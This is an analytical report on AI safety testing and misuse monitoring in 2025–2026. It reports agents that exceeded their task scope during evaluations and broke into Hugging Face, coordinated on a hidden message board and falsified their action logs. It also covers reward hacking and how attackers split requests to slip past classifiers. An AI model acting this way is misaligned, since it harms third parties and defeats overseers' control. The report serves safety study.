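Astra often asked for permission first and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. AISI then tightened the instructions to limit the test to a list of local systems, but Astra still sometimes completed attacks on simulated targets elsewhere on the internet.

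AISI considers the test's main weakness to be that Astra may have noticed the simulation. The 29.2% figure could be too high if Astra attacked more freely because it thought nothing was real, or too low if it behaved better than usual because it thought evaluators were watching. Even if the figure is too high, the attacks are still a concern, because a model can mistake a real system for a simulated one, and agents did break into real systems during tests in 2026.

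OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion about the same model, finding Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. Its evaluations included a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks. Both findings could be right, because Astra might overstep less often in ordinary coding and more often in security work, or it might be better at completing an attack once it has begun one. A developer that ran only one of these tests would get a misleading picture, and a customer would need to know which test is more like its own work.

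### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

A developer may test a model on a thousand requests and then release it to users who send billions a day. If the model fails on none of the thousand, its true failure rate could still be as high as three in a thousand, by the rule of three. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more about rare failures from the same thousand requests.

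Their method uses near misses. A model might refuse a request 9,999 times out of 10,000 and comply once. Testers who ask once will almost certainly see a refusal. They can instead estimate the probability of a harmful answer, by asking repeatedly or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to its possible words. This lets them tell a fairly dangerous request from a harmless one before either has produced a harmful answer.

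A larger set of requests will usually contain a worse one, and Jones and colleagues found that the worst request gets worse in a regular way. Let p(n) be the probability of a harmful answer to the worst request one would expect among n. Then, roughly,

−log p(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that the testers estimate from the ten most dangerous requests in their sample. Each time n grows tenfold, −log p(n) shrinks by the same proportion.

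Suppose the worst of 100 requests produces a harmful answer once in a million tries (10^−6), and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests, the forecast is as follows.

| Number of requests | Chance that the worst one produces a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
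| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

A developer could see a model refuse all of 1,000 test requests and still learn that 100,000 requests would probably include one that gets the model to comply about once in 60 tries. The developer could then strengthen the safeguards before release.

Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of their forecasts for the worst request were that close. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates matter because they give false reassurance.

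An error of a factor of ten is small enough to distinguish one in 60 from one in a million. But the experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, and going from a thousand requests to a billion is a millionfold increase. The forecasts also assume that later requests come from the same source as the tested ones. Attackers change their approach when it fails, so the method should work better for accidents in ordinary use than for deliberate attacks.

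### Dangers that nobody tests for

More computing time, harder tasks and better forecasts help when evaluators have tested for a danger and underestimated it, but not when nobody thought to test for it. For example, a wide safety margin on a cybersecurity threshold doesn't protect against other kinds of harm.

Companies are least prepared for threats they have not identified. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed cover between two and four areas of risk, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. All twelve companies scored between 0% and 10% on having a process to find new kinds of risk. Ziosi and colleagues caution that where they list few open problems, researchers may not have explored the area enough to identify them. Similarly, a framework could list few dangers because the company has not searched enough for others.

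AISI's work on unrequested attacks shows how evaluators come to test for a new threat. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that, as of December 2025, AISI had seen no spontaneous harmful behaviour in the models it tested. Nine months later, AISI found many cases using a test that drew on information from earlier incidents. GPT-5.5 completed no attacks in that test, which suggests that models had changed, not only that evaluators had overlooked something. Still, the earlier incidents helped evaluators decide what to look for. Spotting failures that no earlier model has shown is, according to AISI, an "urgent and open technical question".

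### Warnings that came before release

Testing has nevertheless given useful warnings. Because of what the models had done in tests, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and OpenAI held back Astra's most advanced cyber functions without waiting for a criminal to demonstrate the danger.

AISI also tested Astra for unrequested attacks before its public release, but published the results at the end of September, more than three weeks after the release began. Such a warning can help a developer that receives it early, but it comes too late for a customer who has already given an agent access to important systems.

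These successes were all in cyber security, where testing is easiest. An attack on a copy of a program either works or fails, the attempt harms nobody, and evaluators can repeat it overnight. The best test of biological danger so far took 153 people and eight weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after it ended. A developer that releases models every few weeks can't wait that long before each release, so its decisions about biological danger will rest mostly on written tests. These appear to overstate how much a model can help a beginner and may understate how much it can help an expert.

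## The 2026 accidents in testing, and whether small accidents warn of large ones

A cyber evaluation harms nobody as long as the model stays inside the test, but in July 2026 OpenAI agents got out of theirs and broke into Hugging Face. The model that did most of the damage had no customers, and OpenAI never intended to release it. The accident therefore happened at what looks like the safest stage of a staged deployment.

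### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards, as evaluators generally do.

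The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. On 8 July OpenAI began experiments with tens of thousands of agents. Some had impossible tasks, which required exploiting a flaw that nobody could have exploited. While looking for ways to cheat, these agents found that they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents used this message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

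The agents then reached the internet and found Hugging Face login details that were already public. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which began on 11 July. By then, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. Their written reasoning shows they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but thought the results would help the group. Some other agents read the board and refused to take part.

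According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained passwords and some internal data. They also copied a small part of a private dataset into a public one. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers. The damage was far below any reasonable threshold for a catastrophe.

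METR concluded in late August that the agents had broken into a company mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Fortune had reported a month earlier that they were looking for the test's answers, but that explanation was incomplete. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers, but expected the scorer to reject any they had not obtained by the intended method. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

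### Who noticed

Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's internal network led to a separate investigation, which found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the login details and learned that it had already done so, which is how OpenAI found out that its own agents were the attackers.

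By then the attack was over, but OpenAI had not stopped it. Many agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators that METR identified. METR doesn't know why so many ended together.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. Agents in training left their first message for one another on 12 May. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents on the internet when they should not have been. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the shared service, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. Staff removed the agents' access, made repairs and restarted the cyber evaluations on 7 July. By the end of the next day the agents had a new message board and a new route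 to the internet.

Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to notice some warnings and to act on others. The failure to act is more worrying. The leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, though another team had seen it in use about six weeks earlier. A server had been compromised, so they treated that as the problem and repaired the server.

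### How long discovery and disclosure took

The table gives the delays for OpenAI's main incidents. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates the first to October 2025. The discovery date comes from Financial Express's *Self-generated prompts & deception*, which appears to describe the same incident.

| Incident | Began | Discovered | Made public | Wait before discovery | Wait before disclosure |
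|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model uploads a file so that it can cite it | October 2025 | 25 May 2026, by OpenAI | 16 September | About 7 months | 114 days |
| Agents in training set up a message board | 12 May | Late May, by an OpenAI team | 5 August | About 2 weeks | About 10 weeks |
| Agents take control of an internal service | 26 June | 5 July, by OpenAI | 26 August at the latest | 9 days | Up to 52 days |
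| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July, by Hugging Face | 16 July | Up to 2 days | 3 to 5 days |
| OpenAI learns that its agents did it | 11 July | 20 July, by OpenAI with Hugging Face's help | 21 July | 9 days | 1 day |
| Agents attack OpenAI's research network | 13 July | 19 July, by OpenAI | 5 August | 6 days | 17 days |
| A research model gets limited internet access | About 20 September | About 20 September, by OpenAI | Within about a week | About a day at most | Up to about a week |

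OpenAI disclosed six incidents together on 16 September, between 38 and 114 days after discovering them. It had discovered at least three on 25 May and one as recently as 9 August. The later discoveries had shorter delays because all six were disclosed on the same day, so the delays don't show that OpenAI was disclosing incidents faster. The September incident is better evidence of that, since OpenAI announced it separately and within about a week. By then, OpenAI had adopted a policy of reporting incidents before it finished investigating or fixing them.

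The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents months after they happened. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July, so the earliest breach had gone unreported for at least three months.

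These delays probably understate how long incidents go undiscovered, because the table can't include those that are still hidden. OpenAI's search of its past records suggests that there were many hidden incidents. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Insider, a Russian news site, reports that agents had exceeded their tasks on US federal websites and found software developers' access keys on the Department of Education's site.

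### Why the first stage had the fewest safeguards

Evaluators switch off safeguards, so a model may run with fewer during internal testing than after release. After the break-in, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that its customers' models get. In these preliminary experiments, the tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

A rule that applies only at release therefore covers the model only when it is best behaved. It would not have covered the research model at all, because OpenAI was never going to release it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet Californian and European law, covers models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight.

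Leaving every safeguard on would have hidden how good the model was at attacks, because a misuse classifier blocks them. Monitoring would not have hidden this, since staff can watch an agent without blocking its attempts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company already had monitors that read models' written reasoning. They covered many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations.

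OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents openly discussed what they were doing. However, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so detecting the same incident is an easy test. Alerts also help only if somebody acts on them, which the staff on call in June did not do.

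Internal use can also work as supporters of staged deployment hope. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model for long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not revealed, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring before restoring limited use. OpenAI presented this as evidence for learning by stages in a post published on 20 July, the day it discovered its part in the Hugging Face attack. Staff were watching the model during the internal use and stopped it, whereas the agents in the attack ran unsupervised for days.

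### Pauses and safety cases

OpenAI shut down the research model by 25 July. In August, the company disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for completing tasks, and the agents had learned some of their bad habits from it. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run.

It now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning during all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which the model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When the monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, staff must stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof from June, when the evaluation continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop.

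In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, for 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. During the pause, it sent teams of agents to look for ways out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

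Three days before it resumed, OpenAI proposed a more lasting measure. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, which require the developer to state why it thinks the system is safe and produce evidence that others can challenge.

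*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu Shuqing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's proposed procedure. Someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the team must answer. Senior research and safety leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if staff don't respond to a priority alert in time. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, the company activates a plan to pause every affected run.

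That last provision would have mattered in the spring. A safety case for the May training runs would have needed to claim that agents could not reach the internet except where OpenAI allowed it. By 26 May that claim was false, and a team inside OpenAI had seen this. The safety case could have protected people only if the team's observation reached those with the veto.

By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It had also decided to train frontier models without live internet access. But a company that writes the safety case, chooses the reviewers and decides whether to accept it is still judging its own work. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans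 to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

### The case that small accidents come first

Optimists about staged deployment think weaker systems fail first, in ways that people can see and survive. They can point to the Hugging Face break-in as an example of prevention working this way. The agents were capable enough to cause a serious accident but too clumsy to hide it. They overloaded a server, got in one another's way and left a written record of their plans. OpenAI then found and repaired weaknesses that a more capable model might have used to do more harm.

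A simple model shows how much this could help. Suppose small accidents happen ten times as often as catastrophes would. The chance that at least one small accident comes before the first catastrophe is then 10/11, or about 91%. But a warning is useful only if people respond to it, so suppose that each small accident leads them to cut the rate of catastrophes by a fraction f. If r is the initial rate of catastrophes divided by the rate of small accidents, the chance that a catastrophe never happens is

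1/(1 + r) × 1/(1 + r(1 − f)) × 1/(1 + r(1 − f)²) × …

Each factor is the chance that the next event is another small accident rather than the catastrophe. With r = 0.1, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is about 18% if each accident halves the risk, and about 62% if each cuts the risk by a tenth. If people learn nothing from the accidents, a catastrophe is certain in the long run.

The model assumes that small accidents keep coming at the same rate and that lessons from them apply to the catastrophe. The strongest critics reject the second assumption.

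### The argument that there is only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known version of this criticism in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that until an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, people can make mistakes, study them and try again. After that, a mistake in the AI's goals may be impossible to correct, because the AI can stop people from fixing it. Engineers must therefore develop their methods on systems too weak to overpower them, and those methods must work the first time they are used on a system that is strong enough.

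They argue that no matter how many weaker systems researchers experiment on, the decisive system will differ from all of them in exactly the respects that matter, because it will have options the weaker ones lacked. They compare this with a space probe, which engineers can test on Earth for years but may be unable to repair after launch.

In terms of the model above, some of the risk doesn't fall when people learn from small accidents. If this part is a fifth of the initial risk, there is always about a 2% chance after each small accident that the next event is the catastrophe. Over 35 small accidents, this adds up to about 50%.

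A critic can reply that there may be no sharp boundary between "before" and "after". If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can check whether a safeguard is gradually weakening, and stop when it does. They can also use models they already partly trust to monitor newer ones. But this only works if the steps are small and the failures are visible. Mythos Preview and Astra were large steps in cyber capability, so developers can't count on the steps being small.

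The second condition is the subject of John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Engineers ordinarily build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues that if this cycle works for AI, people will probably survive because they will fix the dangerous problems, so safety researchers should concentrate on the cases where it fails. It can fail if there is a sudden jump to an AI that nobody can correct, or if a problem stays hidden because the AI conceals it or people don't know what to look for. He is especially critical of training a model on human approval, since this rewards the model for making its work look good even when it is bad.

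Wentworth's argument is a reason to study hidden failures, but it doesn't show that they are likely. Any disaster that happens despite trial and error is one that trial and error failed to prevent, however rare such disasters are.

His mechanism did operate in 2026, at least on a small scale. During training, an agent obtained the program it was supposed to recreate, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI later found that this kind of cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common over a training run that contributed to the research model. Training was strengthening the behaviour while the scores looked good, and OpenAI understood the trend only when it reviewed the records after the break-in.

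Agents can falsify those records, and had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. All the cases METR found were small tests, and the reasoning it read was about deceiving the automatic scorer, not people. But METR could not rule out that it had missed more skilful falsification. The investigators could reconstruct the attack largely because the agents had not tried to hide their reasoning. A more capable model that hid its reasoning might leave people with a false account to learn from, which is close to the situation that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

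However, OpenAI did regain control in July. It removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, rebuilt the affected systems and shut the model down. The July agents were plainly on the "before" side of Yudkowsky and Soares' boundary, so we can't tell from this episode whether the same measures would work on the "after" side.

### People who saw the warning and did not take it as one

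A warning shot can also fail because people mistake it for something else. The team that saw unauthorized messages in May, the staff who investigated the alert in June and the engineers who rebuilt the server in July each had part of the evidence. None of these observations stopped the evaluations for more than a few days. Someone who already expected agents to organise themselves might have recognised the danger in May, but the same messages would look like unusual traffic to someone responsible for keeping a server running.

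People who had seen reports of the same accidents also reacted publicly in line with their earlier beliefs. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. One of the outside investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". In September Amodei proposed slowing frontier development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk signalled support. US President Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were among those who resisted, arguing that the industry didn't need new laws to make its technology safe.

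An accident can change what people are prepared to notice, which weakens this objection. After July, OpenAI's staff knew what an improvised message board looked like and had instructions to stop a run when in doubt. The September escape led to a pause almost at once. But staff are now best prepared for a repeat of July, and the next dangerous behaviour may not resemble it.

### Which lessons lasted

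OpenAI got faster at detecting and reporting escapes, but it had not learned to prevent them. Two months after the break-in, when the company was already on guard, a model reached the internet again. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the same month. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the model was worse than its predecessor at telling users honestly what it had done and sometimes went ahead with tasks without permission. Testing succeeded in catching these problems before release, but two months of extra alignment work had not reliably produced a model that kept within its limits.

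The mechanism is now partly understood. OpenAI identified four contributing patterns: cheating for reward, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. Developers can respond by removing broken tasks and rewarding agents for stopping when they meet one.

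That is enough to interrupt one route to harm, but it doesn't explain why some agents joined the attack and others refused, or how a different model would behave. OpenAI says only that the rewards for cheating in training "may have contributed" to the agents' later behaviour. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training and whether the planned remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR had called shortly before the agreement for independent investigations that would trace such behaviour to particular training runs and test whether the developer's remedies address the causes. For now, the public explanation of the causes comes mainly from OpenAI, whose agents did the damage.

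Outsiders have begun to check some of the safeguards. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported on their pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

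## Monitoring for misuse after release

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were doing work OpenAI had given them, on OpenAI's own computers. After release, a developer has to find a few dangerous people among millions of customers, and it may know little more about most of them than an email address and a payment card.

### The path of a dangerous request

A hosted service typically handles a dangerous request in five steps. The times below are rough because they depend on staffing and on how serious a case looks.

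| Step | How long it takes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A misuse classifier reads the request and the answer | Seconds | It misses dangers outside its design and requests that look harmless alone |
| The service blocks the request or flags it for later | Immediate | A blocked user tries another model; a flagged user already has the answer |
| A person reviews the case | Hours to weeks | The developer has not stored enough to judge it |
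| The developer closes the account | Minutes, once somebody decides | The user returns under another name |
| The developer informs the authorities | Days or longer | The user lives where those authorities can't act |

In May 2026, someone asked Anthropic's model Claude for help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause weeks of fever and severe pain. The researchers wanted to find changes that would help the virus spread and escape the immune system. Such research can lead to better vaccines, but it can also produce a more dangerous virus. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a classifier blocked the request.

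Anthropic's staff then reviewed the application. It presented the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military institute, which worried the staff enough to investigate further. They found a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic closed the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the network behind them, and informed governments and other AI companies.

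The classifier had stopped the requests it recognised, but the operator was back within days of the accounts being closed. The platform then began using more permissive models for biology requests that Claude would refuse. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped to edit its write-ups.

Two other scientists in the same report used Claude to study and redesign toxins, and the classifier hardly interfered. Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these scientists were experts working on new compounds that might become medicines or poisons. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably tell what a user intends in such work, and that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the strongest biological capabilities.

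Anthropic withheld the scientists' names because it does not claim that any of them meant harm. Someone who read only the CBS News headline, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, could easily think they did. A developer that reports a customer to the police on the same evidence could seriously harm an innocent person.

### Few dangerous users among millions

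Suppose a service has 100 million users and 100 of them intend mass harm. Its classifier flags 99% of those 100 and 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 99 dangerous users and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged user in a thousand is dangerous.

The classifier is 990 times as likely to flag a dangerous user as a harmless one. But only one user in a million is dangerous, so about one in a thousand of the users it flags is dangerous. Statisticians call the share of all users who are dangerous the base rate, and people often forget it when they hear that a test is 99% accurate.

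Further checks can reduce false alarms. Suppose a slower program examines each flagged user's whole history, keeps 95% of the dangerous users flagged and clears 99% of the harmless ones. Human investigators then review the remaining users, again keeping 95% of the dangerous ones flagged and clearing 95% of the harmless ones.

| After this stage | Dangerous users under suspicion | Harmless users under suspicion | Share who are dangerous |
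|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 99 | about 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Check of the user's history | 94 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| Human investigation | 89 | about 50 | 64% |

The history check also saves time. If 100 reviewers spent ten minutes on every user the classifier flagged, they would need about four weeks. With the history check narrowing the list first, they could spend an hour on each remaining user and finish in a day and a half. But the classifier and history check together miss 11 dangerous users, while the classifier alone misses one.

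These figures depend on each stage using information the previous one lacked. Many of the harmless people under suspicion will be virologists and security engineers, whose questions resemble an attacker's. A reviewer who only rereads the questions will have trouble clearing these people. Knowing where they work or what they asked last month would help more.

A developer can reasonably refuse a request on weak evidence, since an honest user loses only an answer, but it needs much stronger evidence before accusing anyone. *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) proposes an AI safeguard design that separates these decisions. Under this design, software may choose the safest response when uncertain, but nobody may take action against a person without corroboration and approval from an independently authorised human reviewer.

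The defence analyst Ryan Brobst wants AI companies to involve the police sooner. In *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense, he argues that the companies concentrate on weapons of mass destruction and neglect guns and ordinary explosives, with which terrorists kill thousands of people every year. He urges them to help the police and intelligence agencies identify suspect accounts even when no single exchange breaks the terms of use. In the example above, reporting accounts as soon as the classifier flags them would expose about 1,000 harmless people for each dangerous one. Reporting them after the human investigation would expose about 50 harmless people along with 89 dangerous ones. Brobst's proposal is therefore much easier to defend if companies wait for the investigation, although about a third of the people reported would still be innocent.

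### Layers that fail together

A developer can also block dangerous requests with several layers, so that a request succeeds only if every layer misses it. The earlier example of three barriers covered only the extremes, where the barriers fail independently or always fail together. Eslamimehr gives a formula for the cases in between.

Let γ be the chance that some common cause disables all the layers at once. For instance, they might all rely on training data that lacks a certain kind of attack. Suppose that otherwise the layers fail independently, and that layer j then misses a share ε_j of dangerous requests. The chance that all n layers miss one is at most

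γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂ × … × εₙ.

If three layers each miss 10% of cases, and a common cause makes them all fail 2% of the time, 2.1% of cases will get past all three, which is 21 times the 0.1% for independent layers. Three more layers of the same quality would reduce this only to just over 2.0%. A developer that wants to guarantee a rate below 1% must first get γ, the probability of the common cause, below 1%, and improving the individual layers won't do that. Eslamimehr therefore recommends layers from different suppliers, with different training data, that examine different kinds of evidence.

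For two layers there is an exact formula that uses ρ, the correlation between their failures:

ε₁ε₂ + ρ√(ε₁(1 − ε₁)ε₂(1 − ε₂)).

If two layers each miss 10% of dangerous requests and the correlation between their misses is 0.3, then 3.7% of dangerous requests get past both, compared with 1% if the misses were independent. Even a moderate correlation removes much of the benefit of a second layer.

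The mathematics is sound, but a developer has to estimate γ and ρ, for example by having testers attack its system. Eslamimehr's experiments can't provide these estimates for a live service, because they tested how ten models answered 84 single prompts, without tools or earlier conversation. Attackers can also look for a common cause of failure to exploit. For example, if every layer examines one request at a time, a plan split into harmless-looking requests may get past all of them.

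### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a cyber espionage campaign that was using Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

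The operators misled Claude about the purpose of the work, and their software divided each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The operators chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

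Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the group was sending thousands of requests, at several operations a second, which no human hacker could do by hand. So the campaign got past the checks on individual requests, and Anthropic detected it from a pattern across many requests. This supports using layers of detection that examine different kinds of evidence.

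By then the group had taken data from some of its victims. It also seems to have passed its access to other teams for longer operations. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, closing accounts as it found them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. Closing the accounts ended Claude's part in the campaign, but notifying the victims mattered because only they could remove intruders already inside their networks.

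Some of the attacks on the 20 or more targets with no confirmed break-in may have failed on their own, so detection may have done little to protect those targets. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it claimed to have login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic also doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long the company took to notice it.

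Security researchers criticised the report for omitting technical indicators, such as the attackers' network addresses, which other organisations could have used to search their own systems and check Anthropic's account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told the technology site Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. The estimate of 80% to 90% comes from Anthropic's analysis of its own traffic, and Anthropic sells AI for cyber defence, so it benefits if people think AI attacks are formidable.

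The criticism casts more doubt on who the attackers were and how much Claude did unaided than on whether Anthropic found and closed the accounts. Anthropic's September 2026 report partly addresses this criticism by including technical indicators for several newer operations.

### What developers and the British authorities found in 2026

By then, according to Anthropic, every class of attacker it investigated had adopted GTG-1002's methods. One group it found included undergraduates at a Chinese university and targeted about 50 organisations. Anthropic also describes a lone political activist who attacked European parties, media organisations and think tanks. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse, which its automated safeguards and investigators had found. Monitoring therefore catches some people who misuse the models, but the share it catches can't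 be calculated from the number of bans.

Some attacks are now too fast for any human review to stop. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, went from one stolen login to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Only an automatic block could have cut off Claude's help in time. An investigation like the ten-day one in 2025 would have come far too late for this victim, though it could help later ones.

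Criminals also steal the digital keys that customers use to access a developer's models. The activist ran his campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. The requests then appear to come from an honest company that has passed every identity check, so the developer has to notice that activity on the company's account has become unusual.

In the cases it reported, Anthropic found only one misuse of its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes, which was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. This is encouraging, but Anthropic might have missed other misuse. Another case gives better evidence that classifiers help. A researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models limited him to two of Anthropic's weakest models, which Anthropic judged gave him mostly clerical help. A stronger model could have helped him much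 more.

Anthropic has also treated good enough monitoring as a condition for release. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (30 November 2026) reported that the company had postponed the general release of new models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for them.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learns about attacks from their victims, whichever model the attackers used. In November it said that AI-assisted attacks had increased markedly since September. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, attackers were using automated security-testing tools, some of them free to download, to break into organisations and disrupt their work. They exploited familiar weaknesses such as poor passwords, but could find within minutes weaknesses that might otherwise have gone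 unnoticed for years. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* adds that the attackers ran these tools on cheap open models or bought access to other models from illegal resellers.

In the year covered by its latest annual review, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, 80 of them nationally significant, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. These figures include attacks without AI, so they don't measure how much AI contributed. Victims also report an attack only after they notice it, whereas a developer may see one being prepared. But victims' reports are the only record of attacks that used a model outside any developer's control.

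### Screening orders for DNA

A dangerous protein designed on a computer can't harm anyone until someone makes it, which usually requires DNA that carries the instructions for it. Many laboratories order their DNA from specialised companies, which can compare each order with the genetic sequences of known toxins and disease-causing organisms. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls this stage a "key choke point" because it is where a digital design becomes physical.

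Screening works regardless of which AI model the customer used, if any. But AI can help design proteins that no longer look like the ones on the list. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used AI design tools to produce altered versions of dangerous proteins on a computer, then tested whether the companies' software would recognise them. The software failed to flag thousands of the altered versions.

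The researchers had the weakness repaired before they published it. According to *The Paraphrase Project*, they worked with four DNA companies and the makers of the screening software. The engineering news site GlobalSpec reports that the updated software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. Nobody knows how many of the altered proteins would work, because they existed only as computer predictions.

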